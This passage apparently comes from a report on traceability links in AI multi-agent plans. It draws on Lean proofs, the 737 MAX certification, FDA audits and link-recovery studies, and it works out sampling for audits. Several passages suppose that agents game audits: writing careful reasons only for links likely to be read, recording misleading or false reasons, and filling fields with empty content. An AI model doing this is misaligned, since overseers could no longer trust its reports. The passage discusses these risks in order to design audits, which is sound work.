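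Lean accepted the finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. A separate program confirmed that the top-level theorem was the same as the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. This was necessary because Lean checks that a proof fits its statement but not that the statement is the one people meant. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics.

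The agents in this project proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, so fewer than 3% went unused. But a theorem used in one proof may not be needed in every proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the main theorem again in 28.7 hours. Their proof was one-seventh as long and took a third as many output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Most of the first proof was evidently avoidable, even though each piece of it was soundly linked to the main theorem.

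The second team had a head start because Anthropic gave it 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 results from the first run. It worked without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction, and its agents coordinated through an ordinary database. They could organize the work as they liked because Lean still checked every proof.

For most objectives, nothing can do the checking that Lean does for proofs. Even O-1, which looks precise, doesn't define an error, so somebody would have to decide whether a misspelled street name counts. The company could settle that in an afternoon, but establishing the effects of the subtasks is harder. A theorem stays true once an agent has proved it, whereas the claim that T-3 will catch 80% of double entries is a prediction about what suppliers and clerks will do, and it may be wrong.

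The domain knowledge is also open-ended. Mathematicians can list every axiom a proof relies on, but nobody can list every fact about an accounting department that might matter, such as the rule that a resubmitted invoice restarts the payment period. A program should check the arithmetic in the orchestrator's satisfaction argument, but it would have to take such facts as given.

The company therefore has to rely partly on measurement. T-8 tests the new checks on last year's invoices, which would replace some of the guessed removal rates with observed ones before the company changes anything. T-12 measures the error rate, but only after the changes, when the deadline may be close and most of the money may be spent. The orchestrator could instead take a first measurement a few weeks after the checks start, while there is still time to add a subtask.

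## Keeping links correct when the plan changes

Plans change after somebody has linked them. The company in the invoice example may cut its budget halfway through, and the orchestrator may rewrite its subtasks several times a day. A trace link still joins the same two items after these changes, even if one of them now means something else.

### How links decay

When a subtask is edited, its link to an objective can still hold even though the recorded reason for the link is out of date. Suppose the orchestrator changes T-6 from sending suppliers a standard invoice template to refusing any invoice that doesn't use it. T-6 still serves O-1, the target for errors. But the recorded reason describes a template that helps suppliers, and the new subtask can delay their payments, which may violate C-3.

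Splitting an item causes a different problem, because somebody has to decide where each existing link should go. If the company splits O-1 into one statement about double entries and another about all other errors, eight links lead to a statement that no longer exists. Pointing all eight at both new statements would be quick but wrong for T-4, which does nothing about double entries.

Merging subtasks can erase information. If the orchestrator combines T-3 and T-5 into one subtask that checks every new invoice, but keeps only T-3's record, any note that T-5 might delay payments is lost.

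In software projects, too, traceability links can degrade into "a tangle of inaccurate and untrusted links", as the researcher Mona Rahimi describes in *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015). She found this especially common between requirements and code, because developers often reorganize code without updating the links.

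### Suspect links and impact analysis

Many traceability tools respond to a change by marking the links around it as *suspect*, which means that somebody should check them. One way to do this is to store two version numbers with each link, showing which wording of each item the last reviewer saw. For a link between subtask $t$ and statement $s$, let $v_t$ and $v_s$ be those stored numbers, and let $v(t)$ and $v(s)$ be the current ones. The link is suspect if

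$$v(t) \neq v_t \quad \text{or} \quad v(s) \neq v_s$$

*Impact analysis* is the work of finding out what else a change affects. With suspect links, it goes as follows:

1. Give the changed item a new version number.
2. Mark every link to or from that item as suspect.
3. Review each suspect link, then confirm it, correct it or delete it.
4. If the review leads to a change in the item at the other end, return to step 1 for that item.
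5. Stop when no suspect links remain.

The fourth step keeps the marks from spreading through the whole plan, because they spread further only when something else actually changes. Even so, correcting a spelling mistake in O-1 would mark eight links. Cleland-Huang complains in the seminar report that the tools mark links but leave most of the maintenance to people.

### Cutting the invoice budget to $12,000

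Suppose the company lowers C-2, its spending limit, from $20,000 to $12,000 after the orchestrator has finished measuring and sorting the errors. The list of statements becomes version 2.

The only subtask linked to C-2 is T-10, which tracks spending and still compares it with $20,000. The subtasks that spend the money are linked only to O-1, because they don't enforce or check the limit. Checking only the suspect links would therefore miss most of the effect of the cut.

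The missing connection is in the satisfaction argument for C-2, which should say that the planned costs add up to no more than the limit. That argument depends on every subtask with a cost:

| Subtask | Planned cost | Review it after the cut? |
|---|---|---|
| T-1 and T-2: measure and sort the errors | $1,000 | No, the money is already spent |
| T-3: compare invoices with purchase orders | $7,000 | Yes |
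| T-4: correct the supplier database | $3,000 | Yes |
| T-5: reject badly formed invoices | $1,500 | Yes |
| T-6: send suppliers a template | $1,000 | Yes |
| T-8: try out the new checks | $1,000 | Yes |
| T-9 and T-13: write a schedule, request limited access | $0 | Only if the subtasks they support change |
| T-10: track spending | $0 | Yes, it uses the old limit |
| T-12: measure the errors again | $500 | Yes |
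| T-14: watch for changes in payment terms | $1,000 | Yes, but nothing else protects C-3 |
| Total | $16,000 | |

The plan is $4,000 over the new limit. Suppose the orchestrator chooses a cheaper program for T-3, which costs $3,000 and catches 50% of the double entries instead of 80%. The total is now exactly $12,000. But T-3 has changed, so its link to O-1 becomes suspect, and the orchestrator has to calculate the final error rate again:

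$$2.2 \times 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.35 = 1.78\%$$

The earlier plan would have left 1.12%. Nobody edited O-1, but because C-2 was cut, the plan now misses O-1's 1% target by much more. T-8 also has to test a different program. The orchestrator can report these changes, but only the company can decide whether to accept more errors or restore some of the money.

Recorded links will never cover every dependency, so engineers also look at what past changes affected. At the same seminar, Markus Borg presented a tool that does this for an automation company. When somebody reports a fault, the tool suggests which documents the repair will affect. Borg tested it on 12 years of past reports, and its top ten suggestions contained about 40% of the documents that the repairs had affected. That helps an engineer get started, but checking only those ten would miss more than half of the affected documents.

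### A subagent with the old version

The subagent working on T-3 received its instructions, including the full list of statements, before the company lowered the limit from $20,000. An hour after the change, the subagent signs a contract for the $7,000 program, which complies with its copy of the list. T-10 will reveal the problem, but only after the company owes the money.

The orchestrator should send the new list to every subagent that is still working. That isn't enough by itself, because a subagent may be in the middle of a purchase when the message arrives. A program outside the agents could also check the version number of the subagent's list before any step that spends money or is hard to undo, and refuse the step if the list is out of date. Databases use a similar check to stop one person's edit from overwriting another's.

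When the plan changes, the program should check which statements differ, because if it refused every step after any change, a corrected typo would halt the project. A changed goal matters to the subagents whose work links to it, while a changed limit matters to any subagent that could break it. Work returned after the change needs the same comparison before the orchestrator uses it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

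Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading of the angle at which the wings met the air triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual maneuvers at high speed. During flight tests, the company extended it to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall. In 2016, Boeing also gave MCAS more power to turn the nose down under some conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which covers a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

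Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that Boeing had analyzed the safety of Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, but they saw no documented safety analysis of the software after that revision. Revision C covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

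Boeing updated a hazard assessment in 2016, after it had made MCAS more powerful, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. In the updated assessment, the severity of a failure depended on whether the pilot reacted within ten seconds. But Boeing did not update the whole safety analysis.

Marking the link between the MCAS requirements and the analysis as suspect might not have helped, because Boeing had considered the change and decided that it didn't matter. High speed was, in its judgment, the critical case, so adding low speeds required no revision. An engineer reviewing the suspect link could have cleared it for the same reason. Whoever clears a suspect link should therefore record why, and for a change this important, someone else should check the reason.

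The reviewers also found that not all requirements were traceable and that Boeing kept its assumptions in separate documents from the requirements. They found no obvious way for engineers to notice when a change made an assumption false. Boeing assumed, for example, that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the horizontal tail 0.27 degrees per second, so the tail would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time. Boeing also assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement, which would make several false activations no worse than one.

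FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but the agency's certification engineers did not. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals told the inspector general's investigators that Boeing had not informed the official of the changes.

The review also found a gap in ordinary impact analysis. The FAA's rules for a modified aircraft cover the changes and the areas they affect. MCAS relied on the angle sensors, but the sensors fell outside these rules because they had not changed and MCAS did not affect them. The reviewers recommended also examining areas that affect a change. Likewise, in the invoice project, if T-3 starts approving payments automatically, an old mistake in the supplier database can send money to the wrong company, even though nobody has changed the database.

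Other causes had little to do with tracking. MCAS didn't compare readings from different sensors, and Boeing relied on pilots to deal with failures before trying to design out the hazards. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times, and airline pilots had reacted much more slowly in NASA research than the guidance allowed for. The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers to oversee a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, some of whom worked under undue pressure.

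The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in a 2021 report that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It blamed weaknesses in that process, including a lack of guidance on adding new technology to old models. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* explains that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not list MCAS. Better links might have brought the change to the right people sooner, but they would not have added a second sensor to MCAS.

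### A company without the links it needed

Links can also be missing from the start, and a project may not notice until it needs them. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a failed study at a large telecommunications company. The company's testers put a lot of effort into quality, but the quality users saw didn't reflect that effort. The researchers wanted to find out why by comparing the requirements that caused the most trouble with their tests.

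They tried three routes from the requirements to the tests:

1. No direct links existed, because the company didn't require any.
2. Fault reports named the requirement involved, and each had a field for the code change that fixed the fault. From that change, the researchers could have found the tests. But only about 10% of the reports had anything in the field.
3. Developers had to describe each code change on a form with a space for the number of the fault report. A search of several years of these forms found few numbers. The researchers read 50 forms and found that automatic tools had filled in most of them, or that developers had used them to record unrelated tidying.

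The researchers could identify the troublesome requirements but never learned how well the company had tested them. The managers who helped plan the study hadn't known about the gap, since they didn't use those links in their own work. Fucci and colleagues therefore advise asking the people who handle the records every day. They also suggest that companies choose which links they need, then schedule their upkeep like any other task.

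They offer decay as one possible explanation for missing links in large organizations. Each time a team changes a shared component without knowing which records another team keeps about it, the links become slightly less accurate. They didn't test this. The company was also successful, with thousands of developers and millions of lines of code, so they suspected that researchers overstate the need for such links.

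For AI agents, the third route is the most worrying. An agent can easily fill in a required field and will rarely leave one blank, so a complete set of records may contain very little that anybody can use.

### Rebuilding links by comparing texts

When links are missing or too old to trust, a program can try to rebuild them from the wording of the items. The simplest method treats each text as a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words, and scores two texts by how much their lists overlap. T-14, which watches for changes in payment terms, would score high against C-3 because both contain "payment terms". T-4 shares only "supplier" with O-1, so that pair would score low.

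Two measures describe how well such a program does. *Precision* is the share of proposed links that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct links that the program finds. Suppose the records for the original 12 invoice subtasks are lost, and a program matches each subtask to the closest statement. Ten of the subtasks had a parent. The program gets eight of those right and two wrong, and it also gives a parent to T-7 (payroll records) and T-11 (administrator access), which had none:

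$$\text{precision} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 67\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{8}{10} = 80\%$$

The program's links hide both orphans, even though these scores look respectable. The program could avoid this by proposing a link only when the match is strong, which usually raises precision and lowers recall.

Researchers often combine the two measures. The $F_2$ score gives recall more weight, on the view that missing a link is worse than proposing a false one:

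$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 77\%$$

That preference makes sense when an engineer wants to find all the code a change might affect, but less so when the engineer is searching for orphans.

Text matching also becomes less reliable when the plan changes. After the budget cut, T-10 still mentions $20,000 while C-2 says $12,000, so the two texts have less in common just when somebody needs to know that they are linked.

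### What language models add

Language models can match texts that use different words for the same thing. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, June 2026) compared five methods for recovering links on two software systems for which people had already recorded the correct links. eTour, a tourism system, has 58 requirements, 116 code files and 308 links. iTrust, a healthcare system, has 131 requirements, 226 files and 286 links.

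| Method | eTour precision | eTour recall | iTrust precision | iTrust recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSM: shared words | 56% | 43% | 21% | 23% |
| LSI: words that tend to occur together | 45% | 45% | 25% | 26% |
| FTLR: word meanings, sentence by sentence | 51% | 60% | 23% | 24% |
| LiSSA, search step only | 22% | 82% | 6% | 53% |
| LiSSA, with a language model | 41% | 73% | 20% | 45% |

LiSSA, published in 2025, first finds the 20 code files closest in meaning to each requirement. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judges which of those files really belong to the requirement. LiSSA had the best $F_2$ score on both systems, though the comparison favors the first three methods because the researchers had tuned them on the correct answers.

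On eTour, LiSSA's scores amount to about 226 correct links, 327 false ones and 82 missed. On iTrust, four out of five proposed links were false. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models could well do better, but at this level of accuracy a person would have to check every link before relying on it.

Hey and Frattini mainly studied how the writing of requirements affects these methods. They checked 189 descriptions for 28 kinds of supposed defect. Sixteen kinds varied enough to analyze, and 13 of those had at least a weak effect on some measure. Long steps, negatives, words such as "it" that refer back to earlier text, and sentences that don't begin with a noun phrase tended to make matching worse. Details of the software's inner workings, which textbooks tell engineers to leave out, tended to help because the same terms appear in the code.

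Precision was up to about 20 percentage points higher for requirements linked to many code files. This apparent benefit came partly from LiSSA's search step, which always returns 20 files, so more of them are bound to be correct when a requirement has many correct files.

The company's objective has several of the harmful features. All four statements begin with a verb, C-1 begins with "Do so", which means nothing without O-1, and C-3 is a negative. Limits are often negatives, so a matching program may have the most trouble with the statements that restrain an agent. This is only a guess based on two systems that linked requirements to code. An agent's subtasks are written in ordinary language, which should be easier to match.

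### Recording links or rebuilding them

A link recorded when an agent creates a subtask can include the agent's reason and assumptions. A program that adds the link later by matching texts can identify only the parent, at best. It might link T-4 to O-1, but it couldn't recover the orchestrator's expectation that old database entries would cause a large share of the errors.

Recorded links decay, however, and agents that replan often can make this happen fast. Suppose each new plan makes 3% of the correct links wrong and nobody repairs them. After 20 plans, the share still correct is:

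$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$$

Rebuilding the links after each plan would stop errors from piling up, because the program would always read the current wording. But at LiSSA's precision on eTour, about three in five rebuilt links would be wrong from the start.

Updating the old links using what is known about the change is usually better. Rahimi built a tool that compares two versions of a program, recognizes common kinds of change, and applies a rule for each kind to the existing links. The updated links were significantly more accurate than links rebuilt by text matching alone. This is easier for an orchestrator, since it makes the changes itself. When it merges T-3 and T-5, it can record both as sources of the new subtask and carry over both sets of assumptions.

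Links can also go wrong when an agent that works for a long time replaces its earlier context with a short summary. If the summary reduces C-3 to "keep suppliers happy", the agent may create a subtask that offers suppliers faster payment and link it to C-3, even though C-3 forbids any change to the terms. The record would have the right time and a plausible parent, but the agent would have worked from a paraphrase. The numbered statements should therefore stay in a file outside the agent's context, and the agent should reread the current version before it records a link.

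Rebuilt links can still help check the links the orchestrator listed if the matching program reads the original statements instead of the summary. If the orchestrator lists O-1 as the parent of T-7, but the program finds nothing in O-1 that resembles collecting payroll records, a reviewer has good reason to look at T-7 first.

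## Auditing links and what past audits found

The person who records a trace link will have trouble noticing if it is wrong, so someone else has to check it. Auditors check for missing links and false ones. The two best-known audits of safety-critical projects focused mostly on missing links, and both found serious gaps.

### Ten submissions to the FDA

Before a company can sell certain medical devices in the United States, it must send the FDA evidence that the device is safe. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined the trace records in ten of these submissions. They found nine widespread problems that kept the agency's reviewers from judging safety promptly, and the records often cast "doubt rather than confidence" on the product.

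Every submission showed some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance on tracing, but almost all had serious deficiencies, according to Cleland-Huang and colleagues. The infusion pump from earlier, which must stop within one second of air entering the line (SYS-1), can illustrate the main kinds:

| Problem | What it might look like for the pump | Effect on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing path | The company lists hazards and requirements but links none of the hazards to any requirement | Can't tell which hazards the requirements deal with |
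| Missing link | Other hazards link to requirements, but air in the line doesn't | Can't tell whether SYS-1 was a response to this hazard |
| Redundant link | SYS-1 links to a test directly and also through SW-1 | Has to work out which link is current if they disagree |
| Link too coarse | SYS-1 links to a 60-page design document | Has to search the document for the part that stops the motor |

Coarse links hide problems the most, because each one fills its cell in the matrix and raises coverage. Cleland-Huang and colleagues report that these deficiencies together made it very difficult to understand why individual links existed. Paul Jones, who co-wrote the audit, had reviewed software for the FDA. In *Three steps for traceability in medical device software development quality and compliance* (2023), he recalls always looking for enough evidence to justify the company's claim that its device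 worked safely and effectively. A link to a 60-page document does little to help a reviewer find that evidence.

Poor records don't prove that the devices were unsafe. A company may have tested its pump thoroughly but failed to link the test to the hazard. Ten submissions are also too few to measure precisely how common the problem was. If "almost all" means nine, and if the ten were a random sample, the true share of deficient submissions could have been anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

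### Seven projects and four guidelines

Patrick Rempel, Patrick Mäder, Tobias Kuschke and Jane Cleland-Huang published the second audit in 2014. They checked seven software projects from the automotive, aviation, medical and space industries, each against a guideline from its own industry. The aviation guideline was DO-178B, the predecessor of the current standard.

The method depends on the difference between a path and a link. A *path* connects two types of item, such as requirements and tests, while a link connects two particular items. The audit has three steps:

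1. Go through the guideline and extract a model of the item types it mentions and the paths it prescribes between them.
2. Compare the model with the types and paths in the project's own records.
3. List the missing paths, missing links, and redundant or inconsistent data.

None of the seven projects fully conformed to its guidelines. A single missing path could fail a project, so this result alone doesn't show how far each one fell short. But Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe the problems as similar to those in the FDA submissions.

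An audit can report zero missing links for a path because the project has recorded no links there at all. Suppose a guideline requires four paths: from hazards to requirements, from requirements to design, from design to code, and from requirements to tests. A project has linked 20 of its 100 requirements to tests but has recorded nothing for the other three paths. The audit would report that 75% of the paths are missing, and that 80% of the links are missing on the path to tests. On the other three paths, it has no links to examine, so it can't count the missing ones and reports zero. It would also report zero missing links for a project with no paths at all.

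The same thing can happen with AI subtasks. If a company's orchestrators have never linked any subtask to a limit, a program that checks only existing links will find no problems involving limits. The company first has to decide which kinds of link it expects.

The seven projects were largely open source, so they are weak evidence about products that a regulator has certified. One of them, Gene-Auto, developed a tool that generates code from models. Andres Toom said at the seminar that the project ended with a fairly mature prototype, and that its developers had not explicitly traced the code and test cases to the requirements. They were still working out the requirements, so they saw little use in managing links rigorously at every level. That was a reasonable choice for a prototype, but it counts as a failure in an audit against an aviation guideline. Open-source projects also lack the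 certifier who can demand missing records from a company that sells aircraft software.

The two audits are not fully independent either, because Mäder and Cleland-Huang worked on both. They still support each other in one respect, since the FDA submissions came from manufacturers who wanted approval and so had a strong reason to produce good records.

The method used on the seven projects gives little evidence of whether the links are true. A program can detect that a requirement links to a test, but a person usually has to read both to tell whether the test checks the requirement. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, later grouped the possible problems into completeness, appropriateness and correctness. Rempel also warned that people make most trace links and that their mistakes often go undetected.

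### Why companies fall short

At the Dagstuhl seminar, Cleland-Huang offered several explanations for the gap between the links certifiers prescribe and the ones companies deliver. The first is that companies often add the links late, mainly to comply with the rules, as developers told her research group. By then the developers may have forgotten why they made a decision, and the links no longer help them with their work, so they see tracing as a burden.

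She also put some of the blame on the guidelines, which tend to require paths between almost every pair of item types and give only weak reasons for each. Developers who don't understand what a path is for deliver only some of the links. Certifiers tend to accept this, so companies learn that they can safely deliver less than the guidelines prescribe.

Other speakers described similar difficulties. Gilbert Regan said that medical software companies are often very small, with little experience of tracing, and have to follow several standards that prescribe different links. Shiva Nejati had seen certifications where the links between safety requirements and design lacked the detail inspectors needed. The suppliers then had to add the missing detail, which can be very expensive.

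These explanations come from people who know the field well, but nobody at the seminar reported a test of them. One could test them by comparing companies that record links during development with companies that add them before an inspection, or by studying what happens after a certifier starts to reject incomplete records.

With AI agents, the delay is easy to avoid because an orchestrator can record each link as it creates the subtask. But a company could easily repeat the other mistakes. If it requires 20 fields for every subtask and can't say what half of them are for, nobody will have a reason to read them. If it lets work continue whenever coverage is above 80%, people will soon accept subtasks without links as normal.

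Cleland-Huang suggested concentrating on the links between hazards, safety claims, and the evidence for those claims. In the invoice project, a company with little time could first check the links to C-3 (the limit on payment terms) and the subtasks that involve bank details or personal data.

### What inspectors have found since

Government inspections offer more recent evidence, though they don't repeat either audit. The law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025) reports that the FDA issued 45 warning letters about medical devices in 2024. Covington's next update lists design controls, complaint handling and corrective actions among the violations the agency alleged most often that year. Design controls are the rules for planning, reviewing and testing a design. They include some of the records that tracing depends on, but also much else.

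Two letters from 2025 describe faults that an auditor of trace links would recognize. In one, from May, the FDA warned NeuroSync, which makes a virtual reality headset for assessing eye movements. The software's specification required it to alert the user and withhold the results when the data were too poor. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the company had not tested this, so the requirement had no test linked to it as a child.

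The other letter, the FDA's *Mectronic Medicale Srl* (2025), concerns a maker of laser and radio-frequency treatment devices. The company was supposed to document each stage of design under its own procedures. Inspectors reviewed the design files for three product families and found short statements or phrases describing each stage, but no objective evidence that anyone had done the work. A program that checked only for empty fields might have passed all three files.

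These letters show that serious gaps in design records still occur, but not whether they have become more or less common since 2013. The FDA sends warning letters to companies where it has found problems, so we can't use them to estimate a rate for the industry, and Covington counts alleged violations of broad rules instead of missing links. Missing links at a large telecommunications company thwarted a group of researchers in 2022, which also suggests that serious gaps still occur, though no regulator required that company to keep the links.

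### Whether people improve a list of links

A company could have a program propose the missing links and a person check them. This seems sensible, since the program can compare thousands of texts and the person can understand them. David Cuddeback, Alex Dekhtyar, Jane Huffman Hayes and colleagues tested how well people check proposed links.

Their first experiment had 26 participants. They then added more, and *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, by Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, analyzes the results for all 84. The participants were software engineering students at two American universities. Each had about an hour to link 32 requirements to 17 tests for a program that formats code. Of the 544 possible pairs, the researchers considered 23 to be true links.

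Every student started with a list of proposed links and could delete false ones or add missing ones. The researchers chose in advance each list's precision (the share of its links that were true) and recall (the share of all true links that it contained). Some students used one of two versions of a tracing tool, and others worked on paper.

The next table groups the students by the list they started with, where anything above 50% is high. The changes are averages in percentage points, and $F_2$ gives recall more weight than precision.

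| Starting list | Students | Change in precision | Change in recall | $F_2$ at the start | $F_2$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +38 | +34 | 29% | 64% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21 | −11 | 51% | 58% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | −15 | +24 | 40% | 51% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | −2 | −7 | 72% | 65% |

Students greatly improved the worst lists and made the best ones slightly worse. Their final lists were about equally good whether they had started with a very bad list or a good one, and the differences between the final $F_2$ scores were not statistically significant. This is partly to be expected, because a bad list has more room to improve and a good one has more true links to lose. Still, starting with a better program's list didn't lead to a clearly better final list.

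None of the 84 students found exactly the right set of links, although each true link was found by at least one of them. Most finished with roughly the right number of links, but later analysis showed that many had confirmed false links, often the same ones. A second reader may help more with finding missing links than with catching false ones, because both readers may well accept the same plausible mistake.

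Dekhtyar and colleagues examined 11 other factors, including the students' experience, confidence and time spent, and only self-reported effort was significant. The 14 students who said they had put the most effort into checking the proposed links finished with an average recall of 45%, compared with 65% for the 62 who reported less effort. The high-effort group had deleted many true links. This result is less certain than the main one because it relies on the students' own reports. The researchers also ran 66 tests on these factors, and about three would be significant by chance if none of the factors mattered.

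Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar (2018), in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, followed up two habits that earlier work had associated with mistakes. People tended to be wrong when they took unusually long over a link, and when they went back and reversed a decision. The researchers added pop-up warnings to the tracing tool for both habits and tried it on 14 students:

| | With warnings | Without warnings |
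|---|---|---|
| Students | 9 | 5 |
| Precision | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Recall | 96% | 77.6% |
| Time | 82 minutes | 75 minutes |

The evidence that the warnings helped is weak. The groups started at the same size, but many more students failed to finish in the group without warnings. People may also take longer over links that are hard to judge, in which case hurrying people wouldn't make their judgments right. Even with the warnings, about five out of six links on the final lists were false.

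All these results depend on the researchers' answer key. *Automating Requirements Traceability* (2018), which looks back on two decades of this research, acknowledges that other requirements engineers are suspicious of such keys. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that a valid link counts as a mistake if the key omits it. Some of the students' supposed errors may therefore have been reasonable disagreements. The students also worked on a single small project, with no reward for accuracy, so professionals who know their own product might do better.

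Newer programs start from better lists, but people still have to check them. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports a recall of about 60% to 70% and concludes that this is too low for use without human oversight. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) describes a trade-off on eTour, the tourism system with 308 true links between requirements and code. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 two different prompts, the second of which told it to put recall first:

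| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Links to check | 314 | 1,141 |
| True links found | 188 | 269 |
| True links missed | 120 | 39 |
| Precision | 60% | 24% |
| Recall | 61% | 87% |

A reviewer would have to read 827 more links to find 81 more true ones, about ten for each. The researchers consider this worthwhile, and the experiments with students give some support. If reviewers changed these lists by as much as the students changed similar ones, recall would end at about 76% with the long list and 54% with the short one. But long lists can deter people from using automated tracing at all. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) cites interviews in which practitioners said that false links made it unattractive.

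An auditor of AI subtasks usually starts with links that the agents recorded, many of which are probably correct. The students did harm when they started from links like these, so an auditor should mark a doubtful link and say why, but leave it in place until somebody who knows the project has looked at it.

### An audit for AI subtasks

For a plan with 12 subtasks, the auditor can simply read every link. Sampling becomes useful when there are too many. Suppose the company with the invoice project has used orchestrators for a year, and they have recorded 3,000 links. At three minutes each, a person would need 150 hours to read them all. The audit could go as follows:

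1. **Save a fixed copy.** Copy the records, the statements they refer to and the logs of what the agents did, so that nobody can repair a link while the audit is going on.
2. **Check all the records for completeness.** A program looks for subtasks with no chain to a statement, statements that no subtask serves, links to old versions, and kinds of link that are missing altogether.
3. **Define a faulty link.** Two readers judge the same 20 links separately, compare their answers and write down the rules they agree on.
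4. **Read a random sample for truth.** For each link, the reader compares the statement, the recorded reason and the work that the agent actually did.
5. **Read more of the irreversible steps.** These include payments, emails to suppliers and new access to personal data.
6. **Look for the cause of each fault.** If one link is false because an agent misread C-3, search for other links by the same agent to the same statement.

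The third step prevents arguments later. For example, T-5, which rejects badly formed invoices, serves O-1, the target for errors, but it may delay payments and so break C-3. One reader might call its link to O-1 correct, while another might call it faulty because the record doesn't mention the delay. Either rule could work, but the fault rate means little unless all the readers use the same one.

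A program outside the agents should choose the sample after the agents have recorded their links. If an orchestrator could predict which links somebody would read, it could write good reasons for those and careless ones for the rest.

Another AI model could read all 3,000 links much faster than a person. People would then check a random sample of the links it passed to estimate how many faults it missed. They should also read a few of the links it rejected to see how often it raised false alarms.

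### How many links to read

Suppose a share $p$ of all the links is faulty. The chance that a reader picks $n$ links at random and finds no fault is about:

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of the links are faulty, the chance that one randomly chosen link is sound is 95%. The chance that 59 in a row are sound is:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$$

If the reader checks 59 links and finds no fault, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its links are faulty. This means that if 5% or more were faulty, a sample of 59 with no faults would turn up less than one time in twenty. With 58 links, the chance could be as high as 5.1%, which is slightly too high for 95% confidence. The confidence level is not the probability that fewer than 5% of the links are faulty, since that also depends on what the company knew beforehand.

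Stricter limits quickly become expensive:

| To show that fewer than this share are faulty | Links to read, all without a fault | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 7.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |

The last row is calculated for an unlimited number of links. In a set of 3,000, where 0.1% is three links, reading about 1,900 would be enough, which is still nearly two-thirds of the set.

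If one of the 59 links is faulty, the company can say only that fewer than about 8% of all the links are faulty. One fault among 93 links would support the 5% limit, but only if the company had planned to read 93 from the start. If it reads the other 34 only after finding a fault in the first 59, the chance of passing a set in which 5% of the links are faulty rises from about 5% to 7.5%. The company should therefore choose the sample size and the number of faults it will accept before anybody starts reading.

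The calculation also assumes that the sample is random across all 3,000 links. A reviewer who reads 59 links from one convenient project learns little about links in other projects, because one misunderstood statement can make every link in a project wrong. The result applies only to links that existed when the program drew the sample, so it may not hold after the company changes its model or its instructions. The sample also cannot include links that the agents never recorded, which is why the completeness checks have to cover everything.

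The least realistic assumption is that the reader recognizes every faulty link. The students in the tracing experiments accepted many false ones, and a link that an agent wrote to mislead would be harder still to catch. A company can estimate how much its readers miss by planting some false links in the sample. If a reader catches a share $d$ of the faulty links, the chance of finding no fault becomes:

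$$(1 - dp)^n$$

Suppose a reader catches 14 of 20 planted links, or 70%. The company then needs to read 85 real links without finding a fault, instead of 59, to support the same claim. With only 20 planted links, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so a cautious company might assume 50% and read 119. Planted links may also be easier to spot than real mistakes, especially if somebody invented them in a hurry.

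Even a reader who judges every sampled link correctly could miss a problem in a small but important group. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 links belong to irreversible steps. A random sample of 59 would include only about three of them. If ten of the 150 were faulty, the sample would have an 18% chance of including any of those ten.

The irreversible steps therefore need their own sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of these 150 links are faulty, the reader has to check 46 and find no fault. This is fewer than the 59 needed for a much larger group, because 46 is a large share of 150. But seven payments or emails could still have been made for a false reason. Reading all 150 links would take seven and a half hours, which is probably worth it, and would do more good if each link were read before the agent carried out the step.

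## Whether an AI's stated reason for a subtask can be believed

A person who reads a traceability link can judge whether the recorded reason makes sense, but not whether the agent acted on it. Engineers have a milder version of this problem when they add links so late that they have forgotten why they did the work. An AI agent can record the wrong reason even as it creates the subtask.

### How a link can be present and worthless

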